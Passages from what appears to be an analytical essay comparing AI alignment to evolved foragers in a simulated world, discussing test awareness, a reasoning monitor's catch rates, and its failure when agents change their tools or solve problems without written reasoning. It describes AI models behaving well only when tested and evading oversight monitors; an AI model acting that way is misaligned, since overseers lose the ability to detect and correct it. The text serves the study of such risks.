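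But a model that understands what its developers want may also understand that they are testing it, and behave well only for the test, which a forager can't do. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models are getting better at noticing artificial details in tests. This doesn't always make them look better. Models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. Models that did well in the test also tended to do well in real use, so the scores were still informative. Estimates of goal retention based on such scores still have to allow for an error that doesn't arise with foragers.

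Developers can also correct a language model while people are using it. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to decide whether to change course. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the answer is sent. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The frozen foragers, and those whose outer loop has stopped, are therefore a poor match for AI systems under close supervision. Foragers under continuing selection are a better match if that selection acts quickly enough.

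Supervision is less of a difference if the supervisors can't see the problem. Das and colleagues' monitor stopped only about 55% of the harmful outputs when agents had changed their tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves such a monitor less to read. An experimenter could reproduce this in the sweet-food world by continuing selection but counting only offspring born in one part of the grid. Foragers that could tell where offspring were counted might then seek nutrition there and sweets everywhere else.
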